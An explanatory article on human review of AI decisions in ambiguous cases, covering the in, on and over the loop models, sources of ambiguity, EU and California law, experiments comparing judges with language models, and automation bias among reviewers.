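# Human review of AI decisions in ambiguous cases, and whether it will stay necessary

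## What human review means, and what makes a case ambiguous

Human review of AI decisions means that a person approves, checks or overrules what an AI system has decided. Organisations often turn to it first when they let software take part in decisions about people, such as whether a brain scan shows a bleed, whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, who gets a benefit payment or a job interview, or whether a message contains a real threat. The European Union's AI Act includes a version of it.

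Many of these decisions are routine, and the dispute is mostly about the rest. A case is ambiguous when the facts, the person's intent, the rule or the values at stake allow more than one defensible decision. For example, two careful caseworkers can read the same file and disagree about whether a claimant's hardship is "exceptional" without either having made a mistake. A case can also be difficult without being ambiguous. A long tax calculation may defeat most people, but it has one right answer, and redoing the sum is a way to check it.

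### In, on and over the loop

Specialists use the image of a loop to describe a person's place in an automated decision. Bank lending illustrates its variants well because lenders already use AI widely. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 54% of the financial firms surveyed were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling, which estimates how likely a borrower is to default.

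With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. For example, a bank's model scores a loan application and recommends a refusal, but nothing happens until a loan officer signs. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The bank's model accepts and refuses applications within seconds, and the officer follows the decisions on a screen and can stop one before the bank releases the money. With a human over the loop, people set the rules and audit results in bulk, without reviewing individual cases. A committee at the bank sets the cut-off score and compares refusals and defaults across groups of customers every quarter.

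Each arrangement has a typical weakness. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest method, and reviewers begin to rubber-stamp decisions when the volume rises. Monitoring from on the loop preserves speed but depends on reviewers staying vigilant, and their vigilance fades. Review from over the loop can handle any volume but detects harm to individuals late. An organisation can combine these arrangements. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a hospital in which a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer checks many reports for a gradual loss of accuracy, and a compliance officer can order the hospital to retrain the model.

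*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes the positions by the role a person plays, rather than by how much they are involved. A person is on the loop if the process would produce a decision without them but they can prevent, modify or override it. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision until they have contributed. The loan officer who signs two hundred refusals a day unread is in the loop by any definition, but *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that an approval step people complete as a matter of routine provides no oversight. Her colleague who watches the automatic decisions, understands them and deliberately lets them stand does contribute something, because he would have stopped a bad one.

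Usage is not settled. Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as two names for one arrangement, in which a supervisor can take control when something goes wrong. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) adds "human in command", a term from a 2019 European Union text, for people's final authority over a system as a whole. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would rather drop the "loop" wording altogether, because they think the phrase alone lets a company suggest safety without disclosing who is involved, what that person can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention changes anything. Those are the right things to ask about any of the arrangements above.

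### Three traditions and a scale

The phrase "human in the loop" causes confusion partly because its meaning differs between fields. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three. In aviation, the human in the loop is a pilot or operator who supervises automatic equipment and must prevent harm. In the debate about autonomous weapons, it is the person who authorises the use of force. In machine learning, it is someone who supplies the labels or feedback a model learns from. A pilot needs situational awareness and time to react, an officer who authorises a strike needs legal authority, and a person who labels photographs needs none of these. A claim that a product "has a human in the loop" could refer to any of the three roles.

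The engineers who drew the early diagrams meant a literal loop, in which sensors on a remote machine send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to the motors, and the sensors register the result. Wilson and colleagues object that decisions about people rarely have this return path: information about a loan applicant comes from many sources, and the outcome is not routinely sent back to those sources.

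The first well-known graded account of who decides came from that engineering work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. At level one, the person makes the whole decision and the computer only carries it out. At the next few levels, the computer lists options, then recommends one. At level five, it selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it. From level seven upward, the computer acts first, and the levels differ in whether it must report afterwards, reports only on request, or decides for itself whether to tell the person. At level ten, it also decides whether to do the job at all.

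Moving from level five to level six takes the operator from in the loop to on the loop. If an inattentive operator does nothing, the system does not act at level five but does at level six. Being over the loop doesn't clearly match any level, because the scale describes one operator with one task and leaves out the committee that wrote the rules.

### Training and the moment of decision

People also shape an AI system long before it meets a particular case, by labeling the examples it learns from and grading its trial answers. IEEE's *Human In The Loop* describes active learning, in which the model selects the items it would learn most from and a person labels only those. This early input can affect a great many later cases. If the people who graded a chatbot's practice answers preferred a crisis hotline number to a follow-up question, the chatbot may give out hotline numbers in a million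 later conversations.

But none of those graders considers the person in any particular conversation, and none can reconsider what happens to them. Wilson and colleagues accept that this kind of training forms a loop, but they note that nobody designed it to provide oversight. The subject here is human input on a particular case while someone can still change the outcome. Training and review do overlap a little. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers can use people's interactions with a deployed system to train it further, so a careless approval may later become training data.

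### Four sources of ambiguity

Suppose someone messages a general-purpose chatbot late in the evening: "I can't do this any more, it ends tonight." The chatbot can continue the conversation, show a crisis line number, or pass the exchange to a staff member, who may contact the police or a relative. Several of these responses are defensible, for distinct reasons that call for different remedies.

**Missing facts.** The sentence leaves out almost everything a reviewer would want to know. Ten minutes earlier the sender may have asked for help with a resignation letter, in which case "it" is probably a job, or they may have asked how many painkillers are dangerous. The reviewer also doesn't know the sender's age, whether they are alone or whether they have harmed themselves before. These facts exist, so more information resolves this kind of ambiguity, and often one question is enough. *Human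 Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes a similar case in welfare, where a claimant's income records conflict with the income they declared. A payslip or a phone call may clear that up. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself supply the missing fact. A reviewer who sees only the same nine words knows no more than the chatbot, and perhaps less, since the chatbot has the rest of the conversation and can ask the sender.

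**Unclear intent.** Even if the reviewer has the whole conversation, which shows that the sender is 34, alone in the house and in the middle of a separation, the words still fit several intentions. The sender may mean to end the marriage, to end their life, or to hurt their partner, which a reviewer who is thinking of suicide can easily miss. The reviewer is unsure of the sender's emotional intent, meaning what a person feels and means to do, as distinct from the literal content of their words. More information helps, but only up to a point, because people conceal plans and also exaggerate in order to be heard. Some have not made up their minds, and their wish to die can change within an hour, so asking them cannot reveal a settled intention.

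**The rule can be vague.** Suppose the sender answers frankly that they have been thinking about suicide, have no plan, and wrote "tonight" because that was how it felt at the time. The company's policy, in this example, tells staff to call the emergency services when there is an "imminent risk of serious harm". One reviewer thinks that suicidal thoughts at night in an empty house meet that description, and another thinks that imminence requires a plan. They agree about the sender's situation but disagree about what "imminent" means, and another hour of conversation would not settle that. Whoever owns the rule can settle it, for instance by requiring a stated method and a time within the next day. Decisions would then be more consistent, though some on each side of the new line would be wrong. The EDPS draws a similar contrast between confirming that a photograph shows a person at the wheel,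 which takes a moment, and deciding whether it shows an infraction, which takes judgement.

**Conflicting values.** The sender then asks the reviewer to tell nobody. A police visit might save a life, but it might also frighten the sender, expose a private crisis to neighbours or an employer, and deter them from ever telling a chatbot such a thing again. An adult's privacy and right to be left alone conflict with their safety, and reasonable people weigh these differently even when they agree on the facts, the intent and the wording of the rule. Research could narrow the disagreement by showing how often such visits do harm, or how many people stop seeking help afterwards, but it could not establish how much privacy is worth giving up for a given reduction in the risk of death.

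Real cases usually mix these kinds of ambiguity, and the mix affects where a person is useful. Questions about facts and intent concern one sender on one evening, so whoever answers them, human or machine, has to be in contact with the sender that night. An audit at the end of the quarter comes too late. Vague rules and conflicting values recur from one sender to the next, so people over the loop can settle many of these problems in advance, with more time and more colleagues than a night-shift reviewer has. They can't settle all of them, because nobody drafting a rule can foresee every message.

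### When competent reviewers disagree

Finding out whether people or machines handle such cases better requires scoring their decisions against a reference answer, which researchers call the ground truth. A later scan may provide it for a suspected bleed in the brain, but for the message above, the only available answer may be other people's opinions about the right response. Mitchell and colleagues see a related difficulty in the long texts and computer code that current models produce, which often have no single correct version to check against.

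A system's score can depend heavily on the choice of answer key. Suppose a large pool of trained reviewers reads a set of unclear messages and splits 60 to 40 on whether to alert someone about each one. If the majority view is the key, the average reviewer scores 60%, while a system that has learned only to predict the majority scores 100%. The system appears to beat the reviewers by 40 points, although it is no better at predicting what will happen to the senders. If the key for each message instead comes from one reviewer picked at random, the same system scores about 60%, and no system can be expected to do better. A second random reviewer would match the first only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

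The same doubt applies to calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated system is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. If the answer key consists of reviewers' opinions, the 80% is the chance that reviewers would agree with the system, though readers can easily mistake it for the chance that the sender is in danger.

The outcome does not always show whether a decision was right. If the company sends help and the sender is alive the next morning, nobody can tell whether the help was necessary. Similarly, a bank cannot see whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so it learns much more about its mistaken approvals than about its mistaken refusals. A bad outcome also does not prove that the decision was bad, because an event with a one-in-fifty chance sometimes happens.

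Some disagreement is simply error. A tired reviewer overlooks the line about painkillers, then changes her mind when a colleague points it out. If reviewers still disagree after seeing the same evidence and discussing it properly, the cause is more likely the rule or their values. A majority vote then hides a choice that somebody ought to make openly. Recording the split, such as 60 to 40, at least shows that the case was contested.

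There are four competing views on who should decide such cases. The first is that a person should decide every hard case, because only a person can give reasons, reconsider and take responsibility. The second is that human review often fails in practice, so a reviewer's signature may reassure people without protecting them. The third is that only doubtful cases should go to people, which depends on the system being able to recognise them. The fourth is that human input should shrink as a system earns trust. Several practitioners quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) expect this, with people in the loop at first and on the loop later.

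## The case for a human decision in every hard case

Supporters of a human decision in every hard case can accept that a good model is more accurate than most caseworkers over a thousand files. They still want a person to decide the unclear ones because a model can lack a decisive fact, a rule can be wrong for a particular case, and the person affected deserves someone who will answer for the outcome. Better models may supply many of the missing facts, but they do much less to provide someone accountable.

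### A fact the formula never saw

The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957) imagines a sociologist whose equation gives a 0.9 probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on his age, academic field and introversion score. The family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, and no sensible sociologist would stick to 0.9. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are rare and none appeared in the sociologist's sample. The sociologist doesn't need statistics on broken legs, since he already knows that such an injury keeps people at home.

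Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty comparisons between clinicians and statistical rules, and the rules did as well or better in nearly all of them. He thought clinicians should depart from a good formula only rarely, and an example shows why. If a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and 10 of the cases contain an unusual fact, like Meehl's broken leg, that makes its answer wrong, a reviewer who finds all ten corrects ten mistakes. But if she also thinks she sees such a fact in 40 ordinary cases, where the model is right 90% of the time, overruling it there fixes 4 mistakes and creates 36. The 1,000 decisions then contain 22 more errors than the model would have made alone. The argument for a human decision in every hard case therefore depends on whether reviewers can tell real exceptions from hunches, which has to be measured.

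Meehl's broken-leg example needs updating. His equation took three numbers, but a current language model can read the doctor's letter, and it can lower its estimate if someone tells it about the leg. It may still lack access to relevant facts, such as the undocumented hardship the EDPS mentions in welfare cases. A caseworker who phones a claimant may learn that an unexplained payment into her account was a loan from her brother, which nothing in the file shows, but a system that could phone her might learn the same thing. Meehl's example therefore supports only keeping a way for unexpected facts to reach whoever decides, which at present is often through a person.

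Sometimes an AI system receives the decisive fact but fails to recognise it. The EDPS cites a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot did not detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, a combination rare in its training data. A person would usually recognise a truck on sight, but she could only help if she was watching and had time to brake. A system in unfamiliar conditions may not warn her that she needs to intervene.

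### Rules that misfire

In other cases everyone has the facts and the rule still leads to a bad decision. Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general, that some cases don't fit general rules, and that a judge should then correct the law as the legislator would have if he had been present.

A benefits agency might cancel any claim if the claimant doesn't answer a letter within 30 days. One claimant spends those 30 days in intensive care. The agency's software correctly reads the hospital dates in her file but still cancels her claim, because the rule has no exception for illness. A caseworker with discretion would reinstate it. The agency can add an exception for hospital stays, but that won't help the next claimant, who was in police custody, or the one after that, who was nursing a dying parent. People who oversee the system without deciding individual cases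 can improve the rules after each of these cases, but someone still has to decide the claim that exposed the gap.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) of the University of Chicago Law School defend this power to depart from rules. In a passage that Norton and Rapoport quote, they call it a strength that human judges can set a rule aside when following it would be bad morally, socially or as policy.

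Many decision-makers have less freedom than that. Norton, the chief judge of a US bankruptcy court, told Rapoport that if the law and the evidence compel her to create a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it." But she may also add a footnote explaining that she dislikes the result, urge the higher court to reconsider its approach, or warn the lawyers early that they would do better to settle. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* argues that a judge's work has relevant products besides rulings and their justifications, so a machine that reproduced both exactly would still change the legal system. Norton's footnotes and warnings are examples of what might disappear.

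Discretion also has drawbacks. Two claimants in the same position may get different answers from different caseworkers, and an articulate claimant with a moving story may get an exception that a confused one doesn't think to request. Discretion is also hard to audit, because the agency has no complete list of the right exceptions to check its reviewers' decisions against. If it could have listed them in advance, it would have put them in the rule.

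The need for exceptions does not by itself show that a person must make them. An agency could instruct a language model to depart from a rule whenever applying it would be plainly unjust. Researchers can test whether a model would follow that instruction sensibly, and Posner and Saran ran a similar test. Even if the model did it well, many people would object because nobody had given it the authority to decide who gets an exception.

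### Someone who has to answer

One argument for a human decision is answerability, which means that the person affected can ask someone for reasons, get them to reconsider, and hold them responsible. This argument doesn't depend on machines making mistakes. In a 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A person has no advantage in accuracy when a case really is balanced, but Posner wants somebody others can disagree with.

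Some authors go further and argue that a machine cannot supply the right kind of reasons. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* grants that AI judges may one day produce work that nobody can distinguish from a human judge's, but objects that they would reach their results through statistical correlations and causal inferences, so even a correct ruling would lack a proper rationale. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, stress that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This argument is only as strong as its view of human judges, and the experiments described below suggest that view is rather flattering.

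A plan in Nevada shows how a person can sign a decision and barely be able to answer for it. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the state's employment department wanted an AI system to read the hearing transcript and documents in an unemployment case and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would then sign the decision or revise it. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A claimant who lost could still ask the referee why, but the referee might be explaining reasoning he had first seen five minutes before signing. Referees would also have an incentive to agree with the system, because the department would investigate whenever they disagreed, and the plan as described includes no similar check when they agree.

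The referee is in the loop, but to be answerable he would also need enough time to form his own view and the authority to act on it. The EDPS gives an example of people who lacked that authority. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

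Most research on oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the system. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that this focus is misplaced, and that what matters is whether the person subject to the decision can still understand, question and change it. By that standard, a conscientious caseworker who never speaks to the claimant provides only part of what the claimant needs.

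If the claimant's position is what matters, a person may not have to make the original decision. The head of an agency can take responsibility for thousands of automated decisions, and a tribunal can hear the people who object. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right of this kind, modeled on due process, in addition to general regulation of AI systems. Such a right costs less than a human decision in every case, but it mainly helps people who know about it and have the time and confidence to use it. It can also come too late. Someone who loses her only income in March and wins her appeal in June has gone three months without money. The case for having a person make the original decision is therefore stronger where the harm happens before an appeal can be heard.

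### What the law requires so far

The best-known legal version is Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, but the exceptions are wide. An organisation may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision, but a human does not have to make the original decision.

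Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* objects that the law does not define how good this later review must be. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities fill part of the gap by requiring that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that the review be more than a token gesture.

The word "solely" left a loophole, which the EU's Court of Justice narrowed in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score estimating how likely the applicant was to repay. SCHUFA explained its scoring only in broad terms and said that the banks made the decisions. If the court had accepted this, the applicant would have had no way to get the score explained, because the bank could not explain it and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing.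 The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract.

After SCHUFA, having a loan officer at the end of the process no longer settles whether a decision is automated, because the weight the lender gives the score also counts. The EDPS takes a similar view. It thinks that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an organisation should presume that the process is automated and supervise it accordingly. Such reliance is hard to prove, because a bank whose officers reject one recommendation in fifty can claim that they use their own judgement, and the court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

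The same court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. People can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data, and a complex formula alone is not enough. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a looser wording of Article 22 that would let a company use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

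Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many tools for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against other evidence. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

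Article 14 does not generally require a person to decide each hard case, so an employer could comply by having someone on the loop. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law entered into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

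California's governor signed a narrower law, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* describes the duties, which begin on 1 July 2027. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other material, such as personnel records and witness interviews. The employer may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds misleading. The worker must receive a written notice that names a contact, and can ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

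Suppose a warehouse system flags a worker for low output. Her manager checks the scanner logs, finds the figures correct and dismisses her. He appears to have met the duty to corroborate under SB 947. But she may have been slow because she was training two new colleagues, which the logs don't record. The manager would have learned this by interviewing the team, which the law allows but doesn't require. SB 947 therefore protects workers better from false data than from missing facts. The notice tells her whom to contact, but she gets it when she learns of the decision, and it does not amount to a hearing.

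The law is narrow because Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* explains that he did so partly because he disliked its notification requirements. National Law Review notes that the earlier bill would also have covered hiring, promotions, job assignments and independent contractors. The new law does not protect job applicants whom software rejects. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed even the reduced version because of compliance costs and possible penalties. Another new Californian law, AB 1979, goes further in one respect. It bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

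### Federal judges, a language model and a sympathetic defendant

The argument for human judgement should be strongest in courts, and researchers have put the same invented cases to judges, law students and language models. In the first of these experiments, which did not involve AI, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal in a war crimes case based on a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, they varied whether a somewhat weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions.

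The defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question, so judges who simply followed the law would ignore it and respond to the precedent. Law professors predicted that the precedent would have the larger effect. Instead, it had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. With only about fifteen judges for each defendant, the true gap could easily be 30 points larger or smaller.

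In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran describe giving the same case to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, which was the opposite of how the judges had decided. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved much like the model. The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o act more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it explicitly to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

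Posner and Saran think the judges did better. They reason that experienced judges are presumably better at judging than students, so the model, which decided like a student, was probably the worse judge. This inference is weak because judges may be better than students at running a trial or weighing a witness's evidence without being better at ignoring a defendant's charm, and whether they should ignore it is the point in dispute.

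Whether sympathy is a merit depends on the question before the judge. In many legal systems, remorse and good character count at sentencing, and a judge would be wrong to ignore them. But this appeal was about a point of law. The argument from exceptions requires some feature of the case that explains why the rule gives the wrong result, such as the month in intensive care. A defendant's likeability doesn't explain that, so the sympathy effect here looks more like an error than a merit.

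The judges' written reasons make this worse, because they discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. A judge who openly makes an exception gives the other side something to appeal, but the reasons these judges gave did not match what had influenced their decisions as a group. In his lecture, Posner objected to AI judges because their stated reasons may not be their real ones. The experiment he built on suggests that human judges have the same defect, so a losing party may get a hearing and a signed opinion without learning why she lost.

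Later experiments complicate the contrast between sympathetic judges and unfeeling machines. Spamann (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, reports a larger version of the war crimes study with 299 judges from seven countries. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, estimated to be smaller than the effects of irrelevant facts about the defendant and of a suggested prison term. But Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy influenced the decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. It's therefore unclear how much sympathy sways judges. The more consistent finding is that precedent and legal rules had surprisingly little effect on them in these experiments. However, judges in real courts have clerks, opposing lawyers and usually much more than an hour.

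A follow-up by Posner and Saran, *Silicon Formalism*, tested newer models on the car accident case, in which the judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Half the versions used a firm rule that applies the law of the state where the accident happened, and half used a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the most significant connection to the dispute. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time under both. The human judges were inconsistent and occasionally made factual or legal errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they concede that a judge who applies a loose standard may be using discretion that the standard allows. They also tested just one technical question, of a kind that a judge might well leave to a clerk.

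Models have recently done worse on broader legal work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes models taking the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, where candidates have to write a proper judgment. Their factual correctness averaged 72%, but the accuracy of their legal reasoning was below 40%. One examiner said of an answer that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully", which is worrying because a busy referee with five minutes to approve a draft could miss its errors. Newer models may well score higher.

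Models sometimes respond to emotion. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in controversial criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. Defendants' emotional statements sometimes backfired because the simulated jurors took them as signs of guilt or inconsistency. The political leanings Wu assigned to the jurors also strongly affected how severe they were, which partly shows that models play the parts they are given. Posner and Saran's summary, which the chatbot Claude drafted and they lightly edited, attributes GPT-4o's strictness to its "architecture". Wu's results make it more likely that the assigned role matters too.

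### Huq's objection

Aziz Huq, another law professor at Chicago, is the most thorough critic of a right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he observed that European law had embraced such a right and American criminal justice was moving towards it, although no jurisdiction had defined it precisely. He examined four possible justifications for using it against the state: accuracy across the whole population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the state's duty to reason properly about each individual, and harms that spread to other people. He concluded that none supports a general right.

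Machines can be more accurate than people, and where they are, a right to a human decision leads to more mistakes. People have a serious interest in taking part and receiving reasons, but many human officials offer neither, and an agency can let people submit evidence to an automated process and receive an explanation. Human officials also rely on generalisations about groups, which weakens the claim that only they treat people as individuals. Huq worried about a wider harm, the power that algorithmic tools give to those who control them, but having a clerk confirm the output doesn't reduce that power. He tentatively suggested that the evidence points towards a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* states the broader principle that people should be able to insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines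 make them.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) considers the purposes that Article 22 might serve, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He wants legal mechanisms that support human agency more broadly, because people in the loop can no longer provide it on their own.

Huq's argument is strongest against a general right that covers both easy and hard cases. It is weaker for ambiguous cases, which may have no agreed answer by which to compare decisions. Someone still has to choose between two defensible outcomes, and it is reasonable to want that person to be someone who can be removed from office. But that person could be the official who writes the rule rather than a caseworker who sees each file.

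### Whether people find human hearings fairer

People are more willing to accept a decision against them, and to obey the law, when they think the procedure was fair. If they regarded every machine decision as unfair, that would be a reason to keep human decisions however accurate the machines were.

In experiments, people don't reject all decisions made by algorithms. For *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee had people read about workplace decisions made by either a manager or an algorithm. They rated the two as about equally fair at allocating tasks and scheduling shifts. They thought the algorithm was less fair at hiring and evaluating staff, and often doubted that it could judge a person. In a Dutch survey experiment, *In AI We Trust?* (2020), Theo Araujo and colleagues found that people often rated automated decisions as highly as those of human experts,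 or higher.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2023), by Benjamin Minhao Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, is the closest test of a courtroom hearing. In two experiments, members of the public rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than comparable proceedings before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret, and in some comparisons people saw the AI court as no less fair than the human one.

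The gap arose mainly because participants thought a human judge would be more accurate and would consider the case more thoroughly. Doubts about whether an AI judge would let the parties speak or understand their point of view mattered less. These beliefs can change as people see what AI does, and according to *A Right to a Better Decision*, the public may in time call for AI to make governmental decisions. However, all three studies predate the current models, and participants were judging other people's cases, with none of their own money or liberty at stake.

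## The case that human review often fails

The argument for a human decision assumes that the person will notice when the machine is wrong. Critics doubt this, and they expect reviewers to get worse at noticing errors as machines improve. A reviewer who checks a system that is nearly always right finds little to correct, so her attention drifts. She also works through fewer cases herself, so her skill fades. When the system does make a serious mistake, she is less able to catch it than she was before she started using the system.

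### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about industrial control rooms. Engineers automate a task because a machine does it more reliably than a person, and then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed to vigilance research suggesting that even a highly motivated person cannot pay proper attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Taking over is also hard, because operators lose skills they don't use. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators hardly ever intervene.

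In a later experiment, reported in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Suppose a benefits caseworker checks 200 recommendations a day. If the system is wrong one time in ten, she sees 20 wrong recommendations a day and has good reason to keep looking for them. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, she sees about one a week. In ambiguous cases, nobody can show her the right answer, so she may never learn that she missed a mistake, and careful checking brings her no benefit.

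Claimants were still better off with the more accurate system. If the reviewer catches half of the first system's mistakes, 50 bad decisions per 1,000 still get past her, compared with about one if she catches only a tenth of the second system's. Decisions can therefore be better overall even when the reviewer pays little attention. Inattentive review does the most harm when an agency buys a system it would not trust alone and relies on the reviewer to catch its mistakes.

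### Seconds per claim

A heavy workload can turn review into a formality without any gradual loss of attention. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large American health insurer, used software to check whether it would pay for the test or treatment on each claim given the patient's diagnosis. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so company doctors signed off the refusals. According to internal records, they refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit fifty refusals.

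Cigna disputed the account. It said that the software only matched codes and used no AI, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. The reviews could still leave a patient with the bill. Doctors were formally part of the process, but they worked too fast to make any real judgement about a patient, and better software would not have changed that.

Reviewers who want to be thorough can run into the same limit. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI system had graded, less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline answers, or on the kinds of mistake the system tended to make.

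AI agents, systems that carry out many steps towards a goal, send their users a stream of small requests. A coding agent may ask permission to edit a file, then to run a program, then to install something. Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users keep clicking yes but stop paying attention to what they are approving.

### What wrong advice does to experts

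Workload cannot be the whole explanation, because experts also accept wrong advice in quiet experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known example, a 2023 study of breast scans by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the scan looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each scan, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

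Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Some of this gap exists because right suggestions helped, since the study's figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with no suggestion. The simulated system was also wrong on 30% of the later scans, so the effect may differ in size with a real product.

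Later studies confirm that wrong advice misleads experts, but how much varies widely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false markings "unremarkable" 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time in both conditions. Each of these percentages is based on only 30 readings.

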